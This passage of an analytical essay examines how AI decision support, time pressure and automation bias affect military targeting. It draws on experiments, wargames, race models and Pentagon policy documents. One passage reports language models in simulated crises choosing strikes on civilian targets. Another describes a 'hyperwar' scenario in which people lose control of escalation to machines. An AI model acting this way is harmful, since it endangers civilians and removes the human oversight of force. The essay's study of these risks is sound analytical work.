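People who approve fewer AI recommendations aren't necessarily checking them better. Someone who rejected one in ten at random would also show algorithm aversion, but would still let nine-tenths of the errors through. The reported comparisons concern the source of the intelligence, the expected civilian harm and the level of detail, not the time available.

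The finding is hard to reconcile with the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. One reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the personnel behaved differently because researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues think the reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Both the experiment and the reports could also be accurate, because an officer who distrusts software in a study may still approve its output quickly when superiors are shouting for more targets.

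Australian officer cadets mostly ignored AI labels, whether right or wrong, in an experiment reported in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed short films to 54 cadets and then to another 27. In each film, a stranger approached a friendly soldier and the cadet had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those that vision software produces. The labels made no significant difference, even in the second round, when the researchers blurred the films, but the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

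In some of the films, the stranger held an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle. According to the researchers' model, cadets shot a person in military clothing who was holding this camera about two times in three. Correct labels from the machine did not significantly improve their decisions, so the danger in those cases was too little trust in it.

The same can happen in real operations. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified as civilian. The crew, under extreme stress and time pressure, rejected that output. Relying more on the machine might have saved the passengers.

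### What a countdown changes

The military experiments don't isolate the effect of time, so the best evidence comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The table shows the experts' average error in percentage points.

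| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Experts with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Experts moved their estimates further towards the AI's when they faced the countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The increase was modest but larger than chance would normally produce.

The countdown did not make outright automation bias more common. The researchers counted the cases in which an expert first judged correctly whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25 percent of the total, then switched to a wrong answer that agreed with the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7 percent. But the errors made under the countdown were larger, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19. This is only weak evidence for the premise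 that less checking lets through more serious errors, because with 19 cases on each side, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in five.

The results of other experiments differ even in the direction of the effect. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people under time pressure relied more on automation, and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on AI support in emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to accept AI advice when they had more time.

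One possible explanation is that hurried people settle for whichever answer is available first. They may have no time to reconsider a decision they have already made, or to form their own if the machine's answer is already on the screen. Targeting software usually presents its recommendation first, so if this explanation is right, hurry would increase deference to the software. None of these studies tests the explanation in a military staff.

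Taking longer to decide doesn't always improve decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), longer decision times were associated with better resistance to wrong AI advice, but also with more rejection of correct advice. The researchers didn't assign those times, so the slower participants may have been more sceptical to begin with. Higher stakes were associated with longer deliberation and, if anything, more deference to wrong advice.

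### From pathology to targeting

Pathologists and imagery analysts both interpret difficult images with software that is often right, and their mistakes can be fatal. Rosbach and colleagues point out that clinical time pressure usually comes from a high caseload rather than a countdown. A targeting staff with a long list faces the same kind of pressure, along with tired colleagues, impatient superiors and an enemy trying to deceive it.

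Another difference is that a pathologist in the countdown experiment could use extra time only to look harder at the same image, while a targeting analyst with another half hour can find a newer image or search a second database. The experiment may therefore understate what a hurried targeting staff loses.

A direct military test would not need to be very large. If officers follow wrong advice 8 percent of the time when unhurried, researchers would need about 250 independent trials with wrong advice under each workload to test whether a heavier workload doubles that rate. That number is roughly twice as many as the West Point cadets completed on the easier problems.

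### Experience and training

Training and experience could make people more willing to overrule a machine, even when they have little time. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in education. When the AI's label was wrong, professional tutors got the answer wrong 66 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for lay participants. Expertise reduced these errors by about an eighth, which is useful but leaves most of them in place.

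Rosbach and colleagues analysed experience and time pressure separately, so their results don't show whether an expert's advantage grows, shrinks or disappears under a countdown.

Experience with a particular tool may also have the opposite effect from experience in the job. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 500 sound recommendations has little reason to expect a bad one next. As the software improves, staff may therefore find it harder to stay alert to its remaining errors.

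### Fewer errors per target, but more targets

Even if people check a machine's advice less carefully, their judgments may still improve if the machine is accurate enough. The pathologists' average error was 12.2 points with the AI and a ten-second countdown, slightly lower than the 13.6 points when they worked alone and without time pressure. People also make serious mistakes without AI. *Out of three or four in a room* examines four US and Israeli operations in which aerial images were central to mistaken attacks on civilians. Delay can also lead to deaths by letting a dangerous target escape, as General Deptula argued about Afghanistan.

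An invented example separates two comparisons that people often confuse. Suppose a staff without AI wrongly approves 5 of every 100 targets, and 2 of every 100 recommendations from an AI tool are wrong. Careful reviewers catch 80 percent of the tool's errors, and hurried reviewers catch 20 percent.

| Method | Wrongly approved per 100 targets | Targets | Wrongly approved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
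| No AI | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| AI, careful review | 0.4 | 100 | 0.4 |
| AI, hurried review | 1.6 | 100 | 1.6 |
| AI, hurried review | 1.6 | 1,000 | 16 |

Supporters of the tool can correctly say that even hurried review cuts the error rate by two-thirds, and critics can correctly reply that it lets through four times as many errors as careful review would. They disagree about whether commanders would have allowed time for careful review. If commanders use the tool to strike ten times as many targets, the total number of wrongful strikes more than triples, even though each strike is less likely to be wrongful.

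*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises run with three general-purpose language models. Gemini 2.5 chose an average of 0.9 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Llama 3.1 chose about 3.5. No comparable figures are public for real targeting systems. The models tested are now old, and no people played the same crises, so the results can't show whether people would have done better.

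### Deliberating in advance

Staff can also deliberate before an operation begins. In *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary for RUSI, Burak Oktenli contrasts the US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 with the much larger campaign of 2026. In 2025, seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz in about 25 minutes, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The pilots could act quickly because planners had already spent years making the difficult choices, including which weapons to use and how many each site required.

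Oktenli distinguishes scripted strikes from pre-delegated authority, which gives a commander on the spot advance permission to use force within set rules. Planners can examine every target in a scripted strike beforehand, but when they delegate authority they can examine only the rules, and someone must still decide under time pressure whether a particular building or vehicle meets them. The approved target lists and standards that staff use with Maven are more like delegation.

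Oktenli concedes that a few sites under surveillance for years are easier to strike accurately than a long list of targets, and that militaries can't script most combat. But he argues that the 2026 campaign had no step that required someone to ask whether the Minab data was still valid. The warnings that senior commanders reportedly bypassed weaken that argument.

Like Fordow, the school was a fixed site, so staff could have checked it long before the war. The number of targets may therefore explain more of the contrast than the speed of the operation. The clean record of the 2025 strikes is weak evidence, because planners who misidentified one site in 100 would still get three in a row right 97 percent of the time.

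Deliberation done in advance goes out of date unless someone renews it. If target files lapsed without a recent image, staff would have to check them before the rush, provided that nobody could waive the rule to save time. Another safeguard in coalitions is the "red card", a contributing country's right to refuse to take part in a strike that breaches its own rules. Oktenli notes that this right requires a pause long enough for the country's representative to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis.

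Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany propose rules that would depend less on the reviewer. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike every target. AI partly removes that limit. One option would be to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another would be to allow such strikes only against high-value targets.

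A fixed threshold could work even with a hurried reviewer, but only if the estimate of civilian harm is sound. In Gaza, officers often made crude estimates. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that strict limits could encourage defenders to place more fighters among civilians.

### Making people pause

Software designers can make it harder to accept advice without thinking, using measures that psychologists call cognitive forcing. For example, a system might withhold its recommendation until the user has had time to think, or show it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which forcing measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals, and suggest trying them for life-or-death decisions.

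The researchers' own results give some reason to doubt that committing to an answer first helps. Participants in the drone simulation had to record an answer before they heard the robot's opinion, and most of them still changed it when the robot disagreed. Committing first may help only when people have good evidence for their answer.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment in which people under time pressure responded faster if they saw the AI's advice before making their own decision than if they decided first. Their accuracy was similar either way.

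In target planning, staff might have time to make their own decisions before seeing the machine's advice. If this took 30 seconds per target, a list of 1,000 would need a little over eight hours of staff time, or 25 minutes for each of 20 people. Commanders preparing the first day of a war could spare that time, but the crew of a ship under missile attack might not have 30 seconds.

Explaining the AI's advice is a more popular remedy, but the results are mixed. In the Israeli study, more detail removed the participants' reluctance to act on AI intelligence, and the abstract describes their evaluations as more thoughtful. This helps if the advice is right, but it is dangerous if the detail only makes bad advice more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little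 about AI. The most effective designs prompt users to verify the output independently.

An explanation can also rely on the same outdated record as the recommendation, as it probably would have at Minab. Showing the date of the last check beside a recent image would give the reviewer independent information.

### How well the evidence supports each premise

The best-supported part of the argument is that wrong advice from a machine leads some people to abandon correct judgments. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which faulty clinical systems raised the likelihood of a wrong decision by 26 percent. But this can happen without time pressure, so the finding doesn't establish that speed causes the errors.

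The evidence that time pressure makes people check less is more limited. The pathology experiment found a modest increase in reliance on machine advice, but earlier studies conflict. The evidence that hurried errors are more serious comes mainly from 38 misjudged tissue images. Both claims are plausible for targeting staffs, but none of the experiments on cadets or soldiers isolates the effect of time pressure.

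Researchers would need staff records to find out whether AI leaves less time for each decision, and the answer will vary with the commander's orders. They have done the least to test the premise that nothing makes up for lost checks. They have tried a few interface measures on civilians, and the case for advance deliberation rests largely on comparing two very different operations. A useful test would give experienced targeting officers a realistic caseload with some planted errors, then vary the workload, the screen design and the amount of preparation.

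## Models and wargames in which both sides speed up

A commander who wants more time to check targets may not take it if a rival could use that time to attack. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show when two rivals will both act faster than either would like.

### A two-by-two game

Suppose two militaries each choose between a deliberate decision cycle, with time for checks and objections, and a fast one without that time. Each cell of the table lists the value of the outcome to one's own side first and to the rival second. Higher numbers are better.

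| | Rival deliberates | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Own side deliberates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Own side goes fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both sides would rather deliberate together than hurry together. But each does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, because its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival deliberates and 2 instead of 1 if the rival hurries. Both therefore hurry and get 2 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to deliberate doesn't solve it, since each side would gain by breaking the promise.

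The payoff of 4 for going fast against a deliberate rival is based on the assumption that speed brings a large advantage and few errors. If haste causes enough mistaken strikes or unwanted escalation to lower that payoff to 2.5, deliberation becomes the best reply to a deliberate rival, while speed is still the best reply to a fast one. There are then two stable outcomes, both sides deliberating or both going fast, and which one occurs depends on trust. Here, a side does better by deliberating only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival will too. If errors lowered the payoff further, to 1.5, that threshold would fall to 40 percent.

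The payoff of 1 for a slow side facing a fast rival matters just as much. A military that has dispersed its aircraft and built shelters might get 2.5 instead, because it is better able to survive a fast opening attack. If haste also lowers a side's payoff, deliberation is the better choice whatever the rival does, and neither side needs an agreement.

Experts reached a similar conclusion on a narrower question in a wargame run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense reports that they thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols for drones and unmanned vessels even if China refused or cheated. But extra checks before a strike could put a navy at a greater disadvantage than avoiding collisions, which probably disadvantages it little.

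Repeated dealings can also make restraint possible. In the original game, a side that breaks mutual restraint gains 1 point once, then loses 1 point in every later round if the rival never trusts it again. Restraint is worth keeping if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. But this works only if each side can see what the other does, and satellites can't detect whether a staff has dropped its checks.

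The pressure to race therefore depends on how much speed is worth, which is an empirical question. Recent wars provide little evidence, because the United States in Iran and Israel in Gaza fought opponents with no comparable targeting systems. Those campaigns might show what speed is worth against a slower opponent, but not what happens when both sides are fast.

### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

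In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same way. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Small doubts about a rival can together lead a side to go fast. In the game with the 2.5 payoff, a side should go fast once it thinks the rival is more than one-third likely to do so. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the rival prefers speed, which is not enough on its own. If the commander also thinks that a rival who doesn't prefer speed has a 20 percent chance of going fast out of fear, the total chance that the rival goes fast is 36 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2). The commander then goes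 fast, even if neither side wanted to.

AI decision support could increase or reduce the fear of a disarming first strike. If one side can prepare 1,000 targets in a day, its rival may worry more about such a strike. But a side that can recognise an attack and respond in time has less reason to strike first.

In *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article on autonomous weapons, Michael Horowitz warned that a side that expects to lose quickly to a faster opponent has a reason to act early in a crisis or to hand decisions to machines. Rivals also can't count software the way they count missiles, so each may overestimate the other.

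CNAS (2021) describes an extreme version of this, which some Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". In this scenario, fighting becomes too fast for people to follow, and competitive pressure makes it seem necessary to delegate decisions to machines. People might then lose control over escalation and find it harder to end the war. The scenario is a hypothesis about future combat, and it concerns machines that act on their own more than software that advises a staff.

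Overconfidence may be a greater danger than fear. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study of a wargame about cyber threats to nuclear command systems, highlights confidence, some of it perhaps misplaced, as well as uncertainty and fear. An officer who trusts a fast targeting tool too much might start a fight that a more frightened officer would avoid.

### Models of a technology race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

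Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. To the loser, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in skill matter more than cutting corners.

For two teams, the model gives these results, with safety never going above 1:

- If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose *s* = μ/2*e*.
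- If each knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*).
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, so a narrow lead is the most dangerous.

Putting numbers into the formulas gives the chance of disaster:

| | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | Both known to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
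| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when neither side knows anything about itself or its rival. When each side already knows about itself, learning about its rival too makes no difference to the risk in the first row, raises it in the second and lowers it in the third.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a performance lead improves a state's chance of winning, and improves it more when the race is more decisive. At a decisiveness of 5, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning, and at 40 it gives 98 percent. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to determine the winner.

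In this model, better information on a rival's progress leads states to compete less if they find they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they find they are close. In the example the researchers plot, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above it.

The researchers illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented some of the race. Accurate information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of the satellite Sputnik revealed a close race. The United States sped up its own programme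 and launched a satellite four months later. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, asked when states use a technology before learning to make it safe. They found that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and others found in a 2021 model that a wider gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

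These models are only a rough match for the speed of military decisions. They describe a race that ends with one winner, whereas militaries update decision software for years and both sides can use it. An extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which the loser's safety also affects the risk, is a closer match. Both states then take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own caution while its rival gets part of the benefit.

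Also, "safety" in these models means care in developing a technology, so applying it to the time staff spend checking targets is an analogy. The models assume that more care always means worse performance. That may not hold for software that reduces clerical work, because it can make a staff both faster and more careful.

### Whether "arms race" is the right term

Paul Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not fit the usual definition of an arms race, in which rivals raise military spending unusually fast in response to each other. But he thought competition could speed up warfare, and that belief in an arms race could lead militaries to skimp on testing.

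The objection is partly about definitions. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish quantitative races, in which states build more of an existing weapon, from qualitative ones, in which they compete to develop a new technology. Military AI could be a qualitative race even if spending on it were modest.

Other critics think people overstate the stakes. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) calls such forecasts exaggerated and too influential in the debate. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees similar hype in the idea that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could prompt a preventive strike.

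The two-by-two game can apply even without an arms race, because two militaries can both drop checks without spending more money. But the term "arms race" may affect how officials estimate the payoffs. Someone who believes that the first to master AI will rule the world is likely to assign speed a payoff of 4 without asking how many errors it causes.

### RAND's 2020 wargame

In a wargame, people play the leaders or commanders of each side and make decisions as a fictional crisis develops. RAND, an American research institute, used one for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and US allies all had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems.

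The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, recounts the moves. Japan and the United States held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. After that failed, China expanded the blockade, sank an unmanned cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States replied by sinking a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths. China launched a full-scale missile attack, and the two allied fleets withdrew out of range.

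RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa account gives more weight to other causes, which could also have arisen with slower machines. The American players couldn't understand what the Chinese AI was trying to do, and the Chinese players may have thought that attacking unmanned craft carried little risk.

The allies mostly let people decide and put machines in danger, while China did roughly the reverse. The allies' approach was less likely to cause escalation, but it left the initiative to China, which declared victory. This resembles the cell of the payoff table in which a fast side beats a deliberate one. But one game can't show whether the machines or the people playing China caused this outcome, and the Sasakawa account warns that results depend on the participants. The game also focused on autonomous weapons, so it is weaker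 evidence about staffs that use AI for advice.

### Later wargames

A 2023 experiment described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* had a stricter design. Its 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience, led a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power. The organisers randomly assigned them to two groups. Both received the same briefing, except that only one group learned how much AI the rival used. The rival's moves followed a script and became more aggressive in each of three rounds.

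The groups behaved alike in most respects, choosing similar mixes of diplomacy, economic pressure and force and giving similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. Some players wanted to slow operations to allow time for diplomacy. But after the rival's large conventional attack in the third round, players who didn't know about its AI chose a stronger conventional response than those who did.

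CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the sample was too small to support much confidence in that conclusion. With about 14 people per group, a test would reliably detect a difference only if it were roughly as large as the normal variation between players. The one significant difference could also be due to chance, since six independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result about 26 percent of the time even if there were no real differences. Larger groups are possible, since *Human vs. Machine* (2024) recruited more than 100 national security experts for a fictional crisis between the United States and China.

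The CSIS result conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest and is closer to what Emery-Xu and colleagues expect in a race that isn't very decisive. But the CSIS players were choosing how to respond to an attack, while both models are about how carefully rivals develop a technology. The group that knew about the rival's AI also learned that the two sides were evenly matched, and its more measured response may be due to that reassurance rather than to knowing about the AI.

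The script also had the rival escalate no matter what the players did, so restraint could never succeed. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether two sides push each other to go faster, or whether one can persuade the other to slow down.

Some exercises assume that AI speeds up decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes an exercise in which more than 60 officials, technical experts and others discussed four imagined futures. In one, nuclear-armed states were already using AI in ways that shortened decision times. Participants could explore the consequences of this, but their discussion couldn't show whether AI would shorten decision times.

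*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) proposes running simpler wargames many times, with and without AI decision support. Rautenbach writes that much of what people think they know about AI and nuclear risk rests on theory and historical analogy. Varying the deadline separately from the AI advice would also help. Four groups could play the same crisis, one for each combination of short or long deadline and AI or no AI. If only the short deadline caused escalation, faster software would matter mainly when leaders used it to justify shorter deadlines.

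### Nuclear warning

Much of the time pressure in nuclear warning is inherent, because no order can lengthen a missile's flight. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a dilemma for nuclear command systems, whose weapons must always be available when needed and never be used otherwise. Faster decisions help meet the first requirement but leave less time for the deliberation that helps meet the second.

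AI could give leaders more time to decide by speeding up the assessment that comes first. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, staff need 8 minutes to assess the sensor data, and a launch order takes 5 minutes to carry out. Leaders then have 17 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to 2 minutes, they have 23. Software that detected preparations for a launch could give them hours more.

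Amoroso and colleagues consider it necessary to verify the system's alarm. A check that took 6 minutes would cancel this gain, and a longer one would leave leaders with less time than before. A system that scores highly in testing can still raise a rare false alarm, and AI can make perceptual mistakes that a person would easily avoid. The system's reasoning may also be opaque, so finding out why it raised the alarm takes time.

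Even a very accurate system would need checking, because real attacks are rare. Suppose it assesses 1,000 ambiguous signals a year and wrongly reports an attack for one in 1,000 of them. If the chance of a real attack in any year is also one in 1,000, the system would produce about one false alarm a year and one true alarm every 1,000 years.

Leaders may not trust the AI enough for it to save them time. In a tabletop exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues, players had more confidence in human advice than in machine advice, though the researchers didn't establish by how much. A leader who waits for human analysts to confirm each warning gains little from faster software. The researchers also warn that an attacker could feed false data to the AI and leave leaders unable to decide.

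AI could also shorten decision time by changing what happens before a launch. HCSS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch research centre, warns that AI can speed up operations, leaving less time to deliberate in a crisis, and that targeting systems may mistake routine actions for hostile ones. If AI also helped one side find its rival's mobile nuclear launchers, the rival might fear losing them and plan to fire sooner, which would leave it less time to decide.

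Some of the pressure still comes from policy, because the missile's flight time sets a deadline only for a government that intends to launch before the missile lands. A government that can rely on its submarines to survive an attack can wait until it knows whether the warning was real, provided that someone with authority to give the order also survives. In the payoff table, being able to wait raises the value of being slow against a fast rival. It could also give leaders far more time than the 6 minutes that faster software saves.

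## Why militaries adopt the tools: strategy papers, budgets and surveys

In the payoff example, two militaries speed up because each fears a faster rival. Real militaries may buy decision software for the same reason. They may also buy it because they have more video than their analysts can watch, because companies market it well, or because another command already has it. Anyone who wants a slower pace needs to know which reasons apply, since an agreement with China might ease a rivalry but would not fix a shortage of analysts.

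Official documents are difficult to use as evidence of motives because the people who write them usually want money or obedience. An official seeking a budget has good reason to mention China whether or not China prompted the request. It is harder to fake actions, such as which job officials gave the software first, what they paid for, and whether they continued after a supplier left.

| Motive | What the record should show | What would count against it |
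|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Tools designed for a fight with an equal, and spending that follows the rival's progress | Early work on problems unrelated to the rival |
| Too much data, too few staff | First use where the backlog is worst, whoever the enemy is | Spending that keeps rising after the backlog has gone |
| Company sales | Suppliers promote a product before users ask for it | The military carries on after a supplier walks out |
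| Careers and budgets | Leaders reward use of the tools more than results | Commands sign up when nobody rewards them for it |
| Imitation | Use grows faster after a visible success in war | Growth stays the same or slows |

A military with any of these motives could also want speed, so the demand account can be right even if rivalry had little influence.

### The Third Offset Strategy

In 2014 the Pentagon began its Third Offset Strategy, whose main advocate was Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense. The name refers to two Cold War efforts to make up for the Soviet advantage in numbers with technology, first nuclear weapons and later guided weapons linked by networks.

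In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), Work said that most American forces are in the United States, so an opponent that starts a war near its own borders has more troops on the spot and more time. He said China and Russia had "very nearly" matched the American ability to link sensors, headquarters and guided weapons across a whole region, though a few months earlier, according to USNI News (2016), he had said they had already reached parity. He added that both had spent heavily on cyber attacks, jamming and anti-satellite weapons that could break up American networks. The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, had recommended adding AI and autonomous systems to those networks.

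Work gave two reasons for wanting speed. In a September 2016 speech reported in *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016), he said the technology would "buy back the time for our humans to make decisions", which taken literally means giving people more time. In the interview with Eliason, he stressed achieving effects on the battlefield faster. These aims compete, because a commander who uses the saved time to deliberate can't also use it to act sooner.

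This is good evidence for the demand account. Senior officials wanted faster decisions, and named the rivals they had in mind, before Project Maven existed. But Work also said it drove him crazy when people said the strategy was about AI. He saw it as a search for new ways of organising forces, with AI as one of the means. General Jumper's goal of striking within "single-digit minutes" had also led the Air Force to arm drones, which required no AI.

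### Project Maven's first job

Work founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a short Department of Defense memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). It opens with the need to keep an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". But he first assigned the team to help analyse drone video for the campaign against Islamic State, which had nothing comparable to American military AI. The benefits he listed were a lighter burden on analysts, more useful intelligence and better decisions.

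The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel running Project Maven, hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. That is a goal for throughput, and an analyst who can cover three drone feeds instead of one won't necessarily report a truck any sooner.

Hiring could not have solved the problem. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reports that General Shanahan, who oversaw the project, thought adding 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible. In an example from CSIS, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365), which suggests that 1,000 would have made little difference. The real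 requirement is smaller because nobody needs to examine every image of empty ocean, but the military's own drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar's do.

The same explanation appears in later documents for different readers. In the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *RDTE Vol3 OSD RDTE PB21 Justification Book*, budget officials told Congress that Maven would "reduce the human burden of screening". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief and a former head of Project Maven, put it more bluntly at a public demonstration in March 2026, recalling that people who stared at screens for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

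The backlog therefore explains the first product better than rivalry does. Work may still have had China in mind, but he needed a first project, and computer vision was among the tasks that Cukor considered ready for AI. The campaign also offered real footage and users who needed help immediately. An early account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes strong praise from those users and much faster progress than in most defence programmes, which take years or decades.

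### The January 2026 memorandum

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, demanded speed much more explicitly in the AI strategy he issued on 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the new name for the Department of Defense. He wrote "Speed wins" and told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

Hegseth didn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word for whether a system does what its operators intend, while officials often use it for agreement between offices. He was accepting some risk that the software would do something unintended if he meant the first, but only some administrative disorder if he meant the second.

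Much of the memorandum concerns how fast the Pentagon buys and installs software. Hegseth wanted new AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by law. Meeting these deadlines would not by itself make strike planning faster. But one of his seven lead projects covers decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and he ordered measures of "operational cycle-time" for all seven. The unclassified text contains no order to measure wrongful strikes or the time people spend checking targets.

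Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote of a lead over "our adversaries", but he named no rival country. He attributed its pace to US commercial AI companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, likewise promised to "match the velocity of America’s AI industry", according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of War launches AI Acceleration Strategy to fast-track military adoption*. Cukor had already said "we are in an AI arms race" in 2017, and went on to describe the five big internet companies.

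Some of the pressure for speed may therefore come from watching the technology industry, and that pressure would continue even if China stopped work on military AI. The strategy's omission of China's name is only weak evidence of this, though, because part of the strategy is classified and Hegseth's department lists deterring China among its four main lines of effort.

### The March 2026 memorandum and the 2027 budget

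On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war with Iran, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September. That status gives a system its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. In a letter seen by Reuters, he promised tools to "detect, deter, and dominate our adversaries" (Reuters, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*).

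Feinberg's other reasons were stable funding and keeping a "data-driven decision advantage", according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher who studied the XVIII Airborne Corps, told the outlet that Maven didn't strictly need the new status. She thought it was meant to signal to the armed services to start organising training and maintenance.

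The war probably did not prompt the decision. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, had suspected it was coming because the Pentagon had been expanding Maven for a year. In May 2025, officials raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion, citing future demand.

Funding then grew much faster. The table shows funding for the programme that pays for Maven licences, the engineers who connect new data sources, and computing, as reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026).

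| Fiscal year | Planned or requested spending |
|---|---|
| 2025 | More than $103 million |
| 2026 | More than $240 million |
| 2027 | More than $2 billion |
| 2028 to 2031 | More than $1.9 billion a year |

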